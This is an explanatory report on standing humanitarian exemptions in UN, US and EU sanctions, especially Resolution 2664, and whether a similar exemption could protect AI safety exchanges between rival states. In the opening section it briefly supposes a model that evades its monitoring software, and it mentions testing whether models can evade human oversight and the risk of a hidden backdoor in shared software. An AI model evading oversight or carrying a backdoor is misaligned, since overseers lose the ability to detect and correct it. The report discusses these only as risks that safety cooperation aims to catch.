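# Standing humanitarian exemptions in UN, US and EU sanctions as a model for protecting AI safety exchanges

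## What sanctions exemptions are and why AI safety exchanges might need one

Sanctions are legally binding restrictions that states and international bodies place on people, organizations or countries. They often cover conduct that nobody meant to stop, such as delivering food in territory that a sanctioned armed group controls, so lawmakers write exemptions to let that conduct continue. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian work from the asset freezes in every UN sanctions regime (a set of measures with its own targets and purpose). The United States and the European Union then wrote matching permissions into their own sanctions. A similar exemption might protect contact between rival states about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

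Governments can cut off AI safety exchanges most easily in a political crisis, when few people will defend meeting the other side, but that may also be when the exchanges are most useful. If a laboratory finds that its new model can evade the software that monitors it, laboratories in a rival country may be close to building a model with the same fault, and without a warning they will have to discover it themselves. Official talks are fragile even in calmer times. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to open an AI dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the agreement followed a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has since warned that new restrictions on both sides could undermine the dialogue. Catherine Thorbecke argued in a September 2026 column carried by Jewish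 World Review that the talks must be kept separate from the two countries' economic competition.

Researchers can lose contact even when no government has decided that they should. In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading meeting in AI research, published a policy that would have barred papers from researchers at any entity under US sanctions. China's largest federation for technology professionals began a boycott, and the conference reversed the policy after four days, on 27 March, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) explained that its handbook had linked to a US government sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed miscommunication with its lawyers. Weeks later, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology was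 still refusing to count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work.

### Who imposes sanctions, and what an asset freeze does

The Security Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. Article 41 allows it to order measures short of armed force, including the interruption of trade and communications. The first sanctions regime, according to UN News' *UN sanctions*, dates from 1966 and targeted Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The Council creates each regime through a resolution that sets out its measures, such as an arms embargo, a travel ban or an asset freeze. The Council or a committee of its fifteen members then names the targets, a step called designation.

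States also impose sanctions without the UN, known as autonomous sanctions. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of them and keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals, the SDN List. In the EU, member governments adopt sanctions by consensus, according to *The adoption of EU sanctions*, a guide from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Autonomous sanctions matter more for AI than UN sanctions do, because China, Russia and the United States can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so restrictions between them come from national law.

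An asset freeze blocks whatever the target owns and forbids everyone else to give the target anything of value. OFAC describes the block as an immediate, across-the-board ban on transferring or dealing in the property, although the owner keeps title. The US rule also covers any company in which blocked parties together own 50 percent or more, even if the company itself is not listed. The Council of the European Union's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024) describes the ban on giving as a prohibition on making "funds and economic resources available" to listed parties.

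The ban on giving troubles aid groups, and it can also affect scientists. The corrected conference policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law forbids the conference to provide to anyone on the SDN List, even though peer review involves no payment.

UN sanctions bind every UN member state, but they usually reach banks and charities through national or EU law. In the EU, governments adopt a decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union and, for economic measures, a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The regulation applies directly in every EU member state, though each state must set its own penalties and name the authority that handles applications. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *Restrictive Measures (Sanctions)* notes that member states implement some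 parts of UN resolutions themselves because the EU has no competence over them. Britain uses ministerial regulations under a 2018 statute, by its own account in the Council of Europe's *The implementation of United Nations sanctions* (2022). In the United States, one set of OFAC rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) cites both the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for autonomous sanctions, and the United Nations Participation Act, which lets the president carry out Security Council decisions.

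A UN exemption also has to be written into EU or national rules, because a compliance officer in Frankfurt or New York will look for the permission in an EU regulation or an OFAC license, whatever the Security Council has decided. The exemption doesn't cover autonomous sanctions unless the state that imposed them chooses to extend it. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022), China's representative raised this on the day of the vote, arguing that the greatest legal risk to aid agencies came from some countries' unilateral sanctions. Crystal (2023), in *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win*, called China's and Russia's motives self-interested, since both face US sanctions, but accepted the point.

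### One road toll and five kinds of permission

Suppose a medical charity must pay a $50 road toll to get a truck of vaccines past a checkpoint, and the armed group collecting the toll is on a sanctions list. Crystal says aid groups find payments such as road tolls difficult to avoid. Under an asset freeze with no exceptions, the charity breaks the law by paying, and the bank that moves the money may break it too.

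Under a standing exemption, the prohibition doesn't cover the toll, so the charity can pay it without asking permission. The exemption has no end date and stays in force until the body that made it decides otherwise. The exemption in Resolution 2664 was a standing one from the start for every UN sanctions regime except the one on ISIL and Al-Qaida.

A time-limited exemption also allows the charity to pay the toll, but only until a date set in the text. If the charity pays after that date, it commits a breach unless the exemption has been renewed. The Council often starts with a time-limited exemption. For Somalia, it granted a one-year exemption in 2010 and made it permanent only in 2020.

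A general license is an American instrument. The toll remains prohibited in principle, but OFAC publishes an authorization for payments of that type, which anyone who meets the terms may use. OFAC calls these licenses "self-executing", meaning that the charity itself checks that it meets the terms and then pays.

A specific license covers only the applicant it names. A charity that needs to pay a road toll prohibited by sanctions must describe the payment to OFAC and wait for permission. Another charity using the same road needs its own license.

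The EU calls this kind of case-by-case permission a derogation. The charity applies to a national authority, and paying the toll stays illegal until the authority agrees. EU guidance contrasts this with an exemption, under which people can act "without any delay", so the driver could pay the toll and pass the checkpoint that day.

Exemptions and general licenses are faster, but a charity that relies on one must judge for itself whether its toll fits the terms, and it bears the risk of being wrong. With a specific license or a derogation, an official makes that judgment. But Crystal reports that banks have sometimes read a license as a warning sign that the charity's work is close to the limits of what the law allows.

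### What AI safety exchanges consist of

An AI safety exchange is contact across borders about the risks of AI systems. It takes several forms:

- Joint research. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author at all.
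- Conferences and peer review, as at NeurIPS.
- Shared test methods and safeguards. These include procedures for finding out whether a model could help an attacker or evade human oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing them, and that the two could retreat to discussing broad approaches to testing if direct technical exchange looked too risky.
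- Incident notices, in which one side tells the other that a system has failed or behaved dangerously.
- Official dialogues, such as the US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* judged a mismatch.
- Private dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, where participants do not speak for their governments. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* suggests that such meetings share technical details of model evaluations, along with safety methods that do little to make models more powerful.

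The law affects these forms of exchange differently. A joint statement need not transfer any software or controlled knowledge, while a joint test of a model may transfer both and may also involve payments. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities already ask researchers to check foreign collaborators against sanctions lists and to consult the US list of export-controlled items. A researcher can therefore have to consider both sanctions and export control law before a project begins.

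Governments have reasons to restrict some AI safety exchanges. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of their answers and made them both safer and more capable. Tests for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can expose national secrets, and a partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides build. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in cooperating on shared protocols and on verification, meaning technical ways to check claims about AI systems.

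The United States has accepted some risk to make a rival safer before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from this that a country may want to keep its competitors safer to protect itself. However, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and a modern model evaluation may not be simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information. An exemption for AI safety exchanges would therefore need a boundary that covers testing as well as conversation but excludes transfers of capability.

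### Three ways to lose a permission

The simplest way to revoke a permission is for the body that gave it to repeal it. OFAC might cancel a general license, or the Security Council might vote to end an exemption. Repeal requires a decision, so opponents have something specific to oppose.

A permission with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed, so a divided body can end it by failing to agree. The Council's exemption for the ISIL and Al-Qaida regime was set to last two years from 9 December 2022. Three days before it would have expired, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2761, which extended it indefinitely (The Global Observatory, *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime*, 2024).

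An exemption can remain in force and still fail to protect an activity if a new prohibition blocks it. Resolution 2664 lifts only asset freezes, so an embargo on equipment could still stop the charity's truck. AI safety exchanges are more likely to be blocked by export controls, which are separate rules on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required a license for any transfer of Mythos and Fable, two models from the American AI developer Anthropic, to any foreign person worldwide. A second letter, on 26 June 2026, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for the more specialized model. An exemption from asset freezes would not have helped a foreign safety tester who needed either model before then.

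### The question, and the missing proposal

The question is whether a standing exemption modelled on humanitarian ones could keep AI safety exchanges between rival states lawful through a political crisis. To do so, it would have to withstand repeal, expiry and new prohibitions. Such an exemption could only keep the exchanges lawful, and could not make a government attend a meeting or a laboratory share a result.

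No published proposal appears to apply the design of Resolution 2664 to AI. The closest is *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), which recommends narrow exceptions to export controls so that approved organizations can run biosecurity tests with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. US law can treat sharing certain biological information with a foreign colleague in the same US office as an export. A license can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their safety tests within weeks. The article also reports that OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorizations covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

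Both requests, like the humanitarian exemption, involve advance permission for a class of work, but they differ on who may benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the exceptions might cover only people from "specified low-risk jurisdictions", which could exclude the Chinese or Russian specialists with whom contact is most likely to break down in a crisis. Resolution 2664 covers the harder case by permitting payments that may end up with the sanctioned parties themselves. A case for similar treatment of AI has to draw on the wording of the humanitarian exemptions, the procedures for ending them, their record in use, and existing exceptions for technical work.

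## What Resolution 2664 permits, and for whom

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining. Konstandakis, in *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*, reprints the text as a teaching case in the law of war. A preamble gives the Council's reasons, and numbered "operative" paragraphs set out what it decided. Paragraph 1 contains the exemption, and the later paragraphs cover its duration, supervision and relation to older rules.

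In paragraph 1, the Council "decides" on the exemption, having just invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter. *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures*, a Harvard Law School study (Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh, 2024), concludes that this combination makes the exemption binding on UN member states. In paragraph 3, the Council uses the weaker verb "requests" for aid groups.

### What paragraph 1 covers

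Paragraph 1 leaves existing freezes in place, so a listed commander's bank account stays blocked. The exemption mainly relaxes the other part of an asset freeze, the ban on providing funds or resources to listed parties. It covers "the provision, processing or payment of funds", other financial assets and economic resources, and "the provision of goods and services". The Council's earlier exemption for Somalia covered only payments, and only for "urgently needed" assistance. Under Resolution 2664, a bank may process the payment, a trader may supply the fuel, and the need can be lasting, such as a town's water supply.

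The funds, goods or services must be "necessary" for the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or to support other activities that serve basic human needs. The Council did not define "necessary" or appoint anyone to certify it, so the aid group bears the risk of misjudging it. A fee for using the only road to a clinic easily qualifies, but a higher fee for a faster road is harder to defend, although the word "timely" helps if the cargo is food that will spoil.

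Britain reduced this risk when it wrote the exemption into its own law. Under the British regulations, which Lewis and colleagues quote, a person keeps the protection if they believe the payment is necessary and have no reasonable cause to suspect otherwise, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. The resolution has no such rule.

The Council also left "humanitarian assistance" and "basic human needs" undefined, noting in the preamble that needs "differ depending on the specific context". The Council's sanctions committees, which oversee the individual regimes, can fill in some of the detail. In the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice # 7* (2023), the Libya committee accepts as humanitarian assistance anything in the UN's appeals for that country, but does not limit the term to those activities. Lewis and colleagues, using an approach based on human rights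 law, would count food, water, hygiene supplies, clothing, shelter, sanitation and medical care as basic needs. A group that runs schools or gives displaced families legal advice can reasonably argue that it supports basic needs, but it has no definition to cite. Defining AI safety work for an exemption would be harder, because governments agree much less about what counts as safety research than about what counts as food aid.

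At the end of the sentence, the Council declares the covered conduct "permitted" and "not a violation of the asset freezes". Lewis and colleagues set out two ways to read those words. On the narrow reading, both phrases mean only that states must not treat the conduct as a breach of an asset freeze. On the wider reading, "permitted" must add a separate duty, because the Council would not have used two phrases to say one thing. A state would then have to ensure that none of its other laws impedes the conduct, and might even have to assist it. If a state amended its asset-freeze law but its anti-terrorism police kept blocking aid payments, it would comply with the resolution only on the narrow reading.

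The study does not choose between the two. Paragraph 4 gives the wider reading some support, because it gives the exemption priority over the Council's "previous resolutions" in general, not only those on sanctions. But paragraph 7 counts against it. There the Council asked the Secretary-General to report on the harm that other sanctions, such as travel bans and arms embargoes, do to civilians, and to consider "additional standing exemptions" from them. The Council would have had little reason to ask if paragraph 1 had already removed every obstacle. To be safe, a charity should assume that the narrow reading is right.

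### Whose work qualifies

The exemption covers the aid work of organizations in these groups:

- The United Nations, with its programmes, funds, specialized agencies and related organizations. The World Food Programme is an example.
- International organizations. The Council did not define the term, which usually means bodies that states have created by treaty.
- Humanitarian organizations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, and their members. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies has this status, and its members are the national societies.
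- Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that receive funding from one or more governments and take part in UN-coordinated relief. They can take part through a UN response plan or appeal, or through a "cluster", a group of agencies working on one need, such as health, under the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA.
- Employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of any of these, but only "while and to the extent that they are acting in those capacities".
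- "Appropriate others" whom a sanctions committee adds for its own regime.

Under the restriction on partners, a local charity that distributes grain for the World Food Programme can rely on the exemption for that work, but not for a separate project that it funds itself.

The list does not cover a medical charity that relies on private donations and works outside the UN's plans. According to the United Nations record, the representative of the United Arab Emirates accepted on the day of the vote that the resolution covered most aid providers, but he warned that it might leave out some genuine ones and suggested regular reviews. The committees could fill such gaps by adding providers to the list, but the Council gave them no criteria or deadline for doing so. They also decide by consensus, so one member can keep a charity off the list. The Libya committee's 2023 notice repeated the phrase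 "appropriate others" without naming any.

A year earlier, the Council had used a more open design in Resolution 2615, which exempts humanitarian assistance in Afghanistan from the sanctions on the Taliban without listing who may provide it. That protects more charities, but it also makes the exemption easier for a front organization to claim. India's representative, Ruchira Kamboj, told the Council that terrorist groups in her region had reinvented themselves as humanitarian organizations to evade sanctions. With a closed list, a bank can check a name against UN documents instead of judging a charity's motives. AI safety work has no counterpart to a UN response plan, so a closed list of laboratories or institutes would need some other test of who belongs on it.

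The aid work must be done by an organization on the list, but those who pay for it, supply it or move money for it don't have to be on the list. The word "processing" suggests this, since banks process payments and charities seldom do. The British regulations make it clearer by protecting any "person" whose activity is necessary for the aid, as long as an organization on the list carries out the aid. The EU's regulations follow the same pattern. A bank, an insurer or a fuel trader can therefore use the exemption without being a humanitarian organization. If only the charity had protection, it could lawfully order fuel, but nobody could lawfully move the money to pay for it. A bank's protection still depends on whether its customer is on the list, so the bank has to check this before it pays.

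### Reducing the benefit to listed parties

Paragraph 2 limited the exemption to two years for the ISIL and Al-Qaida regime, but the Council has since lifted that limit. In paragraph 3, the Council asked those who rely on the exemption to use "reasonable efforts to minimize" any benefit that reaches listed parties through direct or indirect payment or diversion. These efforts include better risk management and due diligence (checking suppliers and partners before dealing with them).

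Paragraph 3 makes a mild demand, since it does not ask aid groups to prevent every benefit or to take all possible measures. As Lewis and colleagues read it, the Council decided that aid should reach people in areas controlled by listed parties even if those parties benefit. The Council also did not make the exemption conditional on paragraph 3. The two conditions in the British regulations concern the organization and the necessity of the payment. Neither mentions diversion, so a careless NGO would not automatically lose its protection, although its donors might impose stricter terms.

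India abstained partly for this reason. Kamboj had wanted firm reporting standards and a proactive role for the team that monitors the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, and regretted that the final text did not fully provide them.

Under paragraph 4, the new exemption replaced the ones for Somalia and Haiti, left the Afghan one in force, and extends to future asset freezes unless the Council decides otherwise. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to the Taliban sanctions. Some think only the Afghan exemption does. Lewis and colleagues explain that, on another view, both apply, and Resolution 2664 would cover aid outside Afghanistan that might benefit a listed member of the Taliban.

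The Libya sanctions are an example of the priority rule. Under a 2011 resolution, a state had to notify the committee before releasing the frozen funds of certain Libyan institutions for humanitarian needs, and the committee had five working days to object. The UN Security Council's notice on Libya confirms that the 2022 exemption prevails over this procedure if the two conflict.

As one of two kinds of oversight, the Council asked the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, to brief the sanctions committees every year (paragraph 5). The briefings should cover payments that reached or benefited listed parties, any diversion, the precautions in place and the obstacles that aid groups still face. The Council also asked aid groups to answer the coordinator's requests for information within 60 days. By January 2024, according to Lewis and colleagues, OCHA staff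 had briefed the committees for the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, South Sudan and Yemen on the coordinator's behalf.

Paragraph 6 requires the committees to monitor the exemption, including the risk of diversion, and to publish guidance for governments. The guidance came slowly, with the North Korea committee issuing its version in June 2023 and the Libya committee in December. Global Sanctions' *UN guidance on humanitarian exceptions to 3 sanctions regimes* (2024) reported in late March 2024 that notices had appeared for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Britain and the EU had started to change their own rules in February 2023, before any committee had published guidance.

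### Fuel for a clinic: an example

Suppose an NGO supports a clinic in a Somali town controlled by Al-Shabaab, which is under a UN asset freeze. The NGO receives a grant from a European government and takes part in the UN's response plan for Somalia. The clinic needs diesel for its generator, and Al-Shabaab charges a fee on every truck that enters by the town's only road.

| Step | Why the asset freeze is a risk | Words in paragraph 1 that cover it |
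|---|---|---|
| A bank sends $10,200 to the NGO's local account | Some of the money will reach Al-Shabaab | "processing" of funds |
| The NGO pays a trader $10,000 for diesel | The trader pays taxes to Al-Shabaab | "payment of funds" |
| A haulage firm delivers the diesel | The group may gain from a working clinic | "provision of goods and services" |
| The NGO pays Al-Shabaab's local office $200 | The money goes straight to a listed party | "payment of funds" |

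Each step is lawful because the diesel supports medical care, the NGO is on the list of actors, and it cannot reach the clinic without paying the fee. This includes the direct payment of $200, which may look the most doubtful. The Libya committee wrote in its notice that the exemption holds even where funds go to "the benefit of individuals or entities designated" under the sanctions. Switzerland's government took the same view of its own version, announcing that aid groups could pay sanctioned persons where the aid required it.

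The NGO could make the "reasonable efforts" of paragraph 3 by looking for a trader with weaker ties to the group, bargaining over the fee, keeping a receipt and measuring the diesel when it arrives. There may be no such trader. In his September 2023 report, requested in paragraph 7, the Secretary-General acknowledged that aid groups sometimes have to buy from vendors with indirect links to sanctioned parties. If the Emergency Relief Coordinator asks about such payments, the NGO should reply within 60 days.

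Now suppose that the NGO takes no part in the UN's plan, appeals or clusters. Nothing else changes, but the NGO is no longer one of the providers the resolution lists, so the $200 payment breaches the asset freeze. The bank also loses its protection, which depended on the NGO's status. The NGO could regain the exemption by delivering the diesel as an implementing partner of a UN agency, or the committee could add it by name. Otherwise it would need a wider exemption in national law.

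### Asset freezes only

Resolution 2664 applies only to the asset freeze and leaves every other measure in place. The regime on Al-Shabaab also includes a travel ban, an arms embargo, a ban on charcoal and a ban on components for improvised explosive devices. The NGO in the example may pay a listed official at a checkpoint, but it cannot use the resolution to fly him to Geneva for talks about access to the town, because the travel ban still applies.

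It's less clear whether the exemption affects the Council's general counter-terrorism rules, which since 2001 have required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. The $200 fee might therefore be lawful under the asset freeze and still expose the NGO to prosecution. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary state, Arcadia, which has a large Somali community and adds the exemption to both its asset-freeze law and its criminal law on supporting terrorism. Its officials then worry about poor assessments from the UN's counter-terrorism inspectors and from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that reviews states' rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. A cautious government in that position might write a narrower exemption than the Council intended, or leave its criminal law unchanged.

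In North Korea, the asset freeze is only one of many obstacles for aid groups. Between 2006 and 2017 the Council banned a wide range of trade with the country. Resolution 2397, for example, bars states from supplying it with machinery, vehicles or metals, including ordinary aid supplies such as water pumps and steel pipes. According to the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018), which the committee updated in June 2023, an aid group covered by Resolution 2664 needs no approval for a payment that would otherwise breach the asset freeze. It still needs the committee's approval, case by case, for anything that another measure prohibits. A charity may therefore pay a listed North Korean company to install a pump but may not ship the pump until the committee agrees.

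The charity's application to the committee should list every item and its quantity, with the maker and model where possible, and give the recipients, shipping dates and routes, ports, payments and all parties involved. It should also explain how the charity will keep the goods from being diverted. The charity normally applies through its own government. If its government cannot help, it may go through the UN's senior official for North Korea, and if that fails, it may write to the committee's secretary. UN agencies, the Red Cross bodies, groups with two or more recent approvals and anyone responding to an emergency can apply directly.

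An approval normally lasts nine months, and the committee wants the charity to make no more than three shipments per project in that time. If the charity changes the quantities or the shipping plan, it must write to the committee again. It also still needs any license that national law requires.

Unlike Resolution 2664, the procedure gives a charity an approval letter to show. The committee publishes each letter with its list of goods, so banks, suppliers and customs officers can check it. A bank handling a payment under the standing exemption has no such letter and must work out from the resolution's text whether the payment qualifies. Banks can still refuse to take part when a charity has an approval letter. In the same notice, the committee acknowledged an "urgent need" for a stable banking channel for aid to North Korea and said it was still working on one.

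The greater weakness of case-by-case approval is political, because the committee decides by consensus and a single member can stop an application that meets every requirement. According to RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026), Russia's foreign ministry welcomed a US decision in June 2026 to stop blocking consideration of exemptions for aid projects in North Korea. RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency reporting on a rival, so its account calls for some caution, but the committee's rules do allow one member's objection to have this effect. On 18 September the committee cleared IGNIS Community, a US nonprofit, to send medical equipment for North Korean children with developmental disabilities. It was the first humanitarian exemption the committee had confirmed in four months, as Reddy (2026) reports in *US nonprofit cleared to send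 medical equipment for North Korean children*. Unless IGNIS obtained different terms, it has nine months from the date of the approval letter to complete the delivery before it must ask for more time.

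## Why the UN exemption needs no renewal and is hard to repeal

The Security Council used to decide on humanitarian exemptions one sanctions regime at a time, and aid groups had no exemption under a regime until the Council granted one. Since December 2022, a standing exemption has applied to UN asset freezes unless the Council decides otherwise. This makes the exemption hard to repeal, because members can block a decision much more easily than the Council can make one.

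### From one-year exemptions to a general rule

Resolution 1916 of 2010 created a one-year exemption for Somalia, which the Council had to keep renewing until Resolution 2551 removed the end date in 2020. During that decade, a charity planning a two-year project in Somalia could not be sure that payments allowed in the first year would still be lawful in the second.

The UN Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan from its sanctions in December 2021, four months after the Taliban took power. It set no end date in Resolution 2615 but said it intended to review the exemption after a year, according to *Afghanistan* (2021) by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work. A review is safer for aid groups than an expiry date because the exemption continues even if the review never happens or ends in disagreement. Three years later, in Resolution 2763,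 the Council recalled the exemption as still in effect.

In October 2022, the Council wrote the exemption for Haiti into Resolution 2653, which also created the asset freeze, so aid groups there never had to work under a freeze without an exemption. The Council took the list of aid providers from its earlier Somalia exemption and the phrase about "basic human needs" from its earlier Afghan one, and used both again in Resolution 2664.

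Each of these exemptions required a separate negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment argues that this process wasted time in Somalia and Afghanistan, and notes that the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia blamed some of the deaths in the 2011 famine on slow international action. The famine is imperfect evidence of delay at the Security Council, because the Council had exempted aid payments more than a year before the famine began. Afghanistan is the better example, because aid groups there worked under a Taliban government for four months before they got an exemption.

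Ireland and the United States circulated the first draft of a general exemption on 2 November 2022, less than two weeks after the Haiti resolution. Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2022) describes the negotiations as difficult. Some members wanted to keep considering the humanitarian effects of each regime separately. In the United Nations record, China's representative reminded the Council that China had called for a standing arrangement for certain aid agencies in February 2022. In the negotiations, however, China and Russia wanted a shorter list of providers and wanted the Council to address other UN measures and national sanctions as well.

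Ireland and the United States put their third draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected on 6 December. The final text included a request for the report they wanted on the harm done by travel bans and arms embargoes, but not their language on national sanctions. It also no longer listed contractors among the aid providers. Fifty-three states co-sponsored the resolution, and the Council adopted it on 9 December, with only India abstaining.

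### How the default works

Paragraph 1 of the resolution covers the asset freezes in force in December 2022. Paragraph 4 extends the exemption to any asset freeze "imposed or renewed" later, unless the Council makes "an explicit decision" to the contrary. If the Council freezes the assets of another armed group next year and the resolution does not mention aid, a charity on the list of providers may pay that group's road toll from the first day. Members who want to stop such payments must add an exclusion to the resolution and win the vote on it.

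The Security Council extends many of its sanctions regimes for a year at a time, but the humanitarian exemption stays in force without a new vote. In September 2025, for example, the Council extended the Sudan sanctions, including the asset freezes, until 12 September 2026, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions* records. If members had failed to agree, the UN freezes would have lapsed, and aid groups would no longer have needed a UN exemption from them.

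Renewals do give opponents of the exemption a chance to weaken it. A permanent member could refuse to extend a sanctions regime unless the new resolution ended the exemption for humanitarian payments under that regime. Other members might accept if they cared more about keeping an arms embargo than about protecting aid. They could also refuse and let the regime lapse, but countries that want the sanctions would be reluctant to do that.

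### The voting arithmetic

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a resolution on sanctions needs nine votes in favour from the Security Council's fifteen members. Any permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States) can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Any seven members can also block it together by voting against it or abstaining.

This rule protects a standing exemption but endangers one that needs renewal, as the same votes show in each case:

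| Vote on a draft resolution | If the draft would repeal a standing exemption | If the draft would renew an expiring exemption |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 members in favour | The exemption ends | The exemption continues |
| 14 in favour, one permanent member against | The exemption continues | The exemption ends |
| 8 in favour, 7 abstaining | The exemption continues | The exemption ends |
| No vote, because members cannot agree on a text | The exemption continues | The exemption ends |

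Repealing Resolution 2664 would require nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, all of which voted for it in 2022.

An exemption for AI safety exchanges would not automatically be protected by a veto, because it would mostly have to be written into national law, which a government can usually change without other countries' consent. Omitting an expiry date would still keep the exemption from lapsing through neglect or deadlock. To make repeal harder too, its drafters would need a substitute for the veto, such as a treaty requiring several governments to agree before the exemption ends.

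### What happened to cross-border aid in Syria

The risk of a permission that needs renewal became clear in north-west Syria. In July 2014, the Council's Resolution 2165 authorized UN agencies to bring aid across Syria's borders into areas outside government control, without the government's consent. It initially allowed four crossings, but by 2020 only Bab al-Hawa, on the Turkish border, remained.

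China and Russia saw the arrangement as an extraordinary measure that undermined Syrian sovereignty, and wanted aid to go through government-held territory instead. From 2019, all but two renewals came only after rival drafts, vetoes or failed votes, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023).

The authorization was due to expire on 10 July 2023. Brazil and Switzerland, which drafted the renewal, first proposed twelve months, while Russia proposed six. The United Arab Emirates relayed a suggestion from Russia and Syria to renew it for six months, then three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. Brazil and Switzerland left this suggestion out because they thought most members would reject it, and settled on nine months without that condition. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including Russia's request for a report on the effects of national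 sanctions.

The Council voted on both drafts on 11 July, the day after the authorization expired. Thirteen members voted for the nine-month extension, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to the UN account of the meeting. China and Russia then voted for Russia's six-month draft, while Britain, France and the United States voted against it and the ten elected members abstained. The authorization was not renewed, although every Council member had voted for one of the two extensions.

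Russia had vetoed drafts on cross-border aid to Syria four times since 2019, and Council members had always agreed on a text afterward. This time Russia refused to continue. It also ruled out a short "technical rollover" of the existing authorization unless the Council accepted the Russian draft, according to PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey*.

UN aid through Bab al-Hawa stopped for ten weeks. About 85 percent of cross-border deliveries had used the crossing since 2014, according to UN News, and the US ambassador told the Council that the arrangement helped 2.7 million people a month. OCHA reported that UN deliveries through the crossing resumed on 19 September, when 17 trucks entered. In the meantime, some aid still reached the region through Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, two smaller crossings that stayed in use because the Syrian government had opened them after the earthquakes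 of February 2023.

On 13 July, two days after the veto, the Syrian government offered the UN six months' use of the Bab al-Hawa crossing, on condition that the UN have no contact with groups Syria called terrorist and that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise distribution. OCHA objected that the UN had to deal with whoever controlled the area, and that neither organization was present there. The UN and Syria reached an understanding in August and the crossing reopened, but UN agencies now depended on the consent of one side in the war.

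The Syrian authorization is only partly comparable to Resolution 2664. It allowed UN agencies to enter Syria against the government's wishes. Resolution 2664 only relaxes a prohibition that the Council itself imposed and gives nobody a right to enter a country, so governments have less reason to oppose it. Russia was also defending its ally Syria's claim to control its own borders.

A lapsed exemption could do wider harm in one respect than a lapsed Council authorization for aid convoys. Sight Magazine reported that private charities and individual states had long sent their own convoys into north-west Syria. They did not need the Council's authorization. When an exemption from an asset freeze lapses, however, the prohibition applies again to everyone who handles the aid, including private charities, banks and fuel traders.

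Short renewals make aid hard to plan even when they pass. France told the Council in 2023 that aid groups needed a one-year authorization to plan their operations, and that Russia's six-month extension would have run out in winter. The Devex opinion article *This UN Security Council resolution is a win for humanitarians* supported the open-ended design of Resolution 2664, predicting that annual votes would become politicized and weaken the exemption over time. The history of the Syrian crossings supports that prediction, though the dispute over Syria was unusually bitter.

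### The two-year trial for ISIL and Al-Qaida

The humanitarian exemption of 2022 was open-ended except for the ISIL and Al-Qaida regime, which was also the largest UN regime, with more than 300 names on its list. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia worried that aid would reach terrorists, and thought the risk greater because the listed groups and people were spread over many countries. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Britain argued instead that an exemption would achieve little if it left out the regime that affected so many places.

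Ireland and the United States first offered a review after two years, which would have left the exemption in force if members then disagreed. The sceptics insisted on an expiry date. France and India wanted the exemption to expire after one year, but the Council settled on two.

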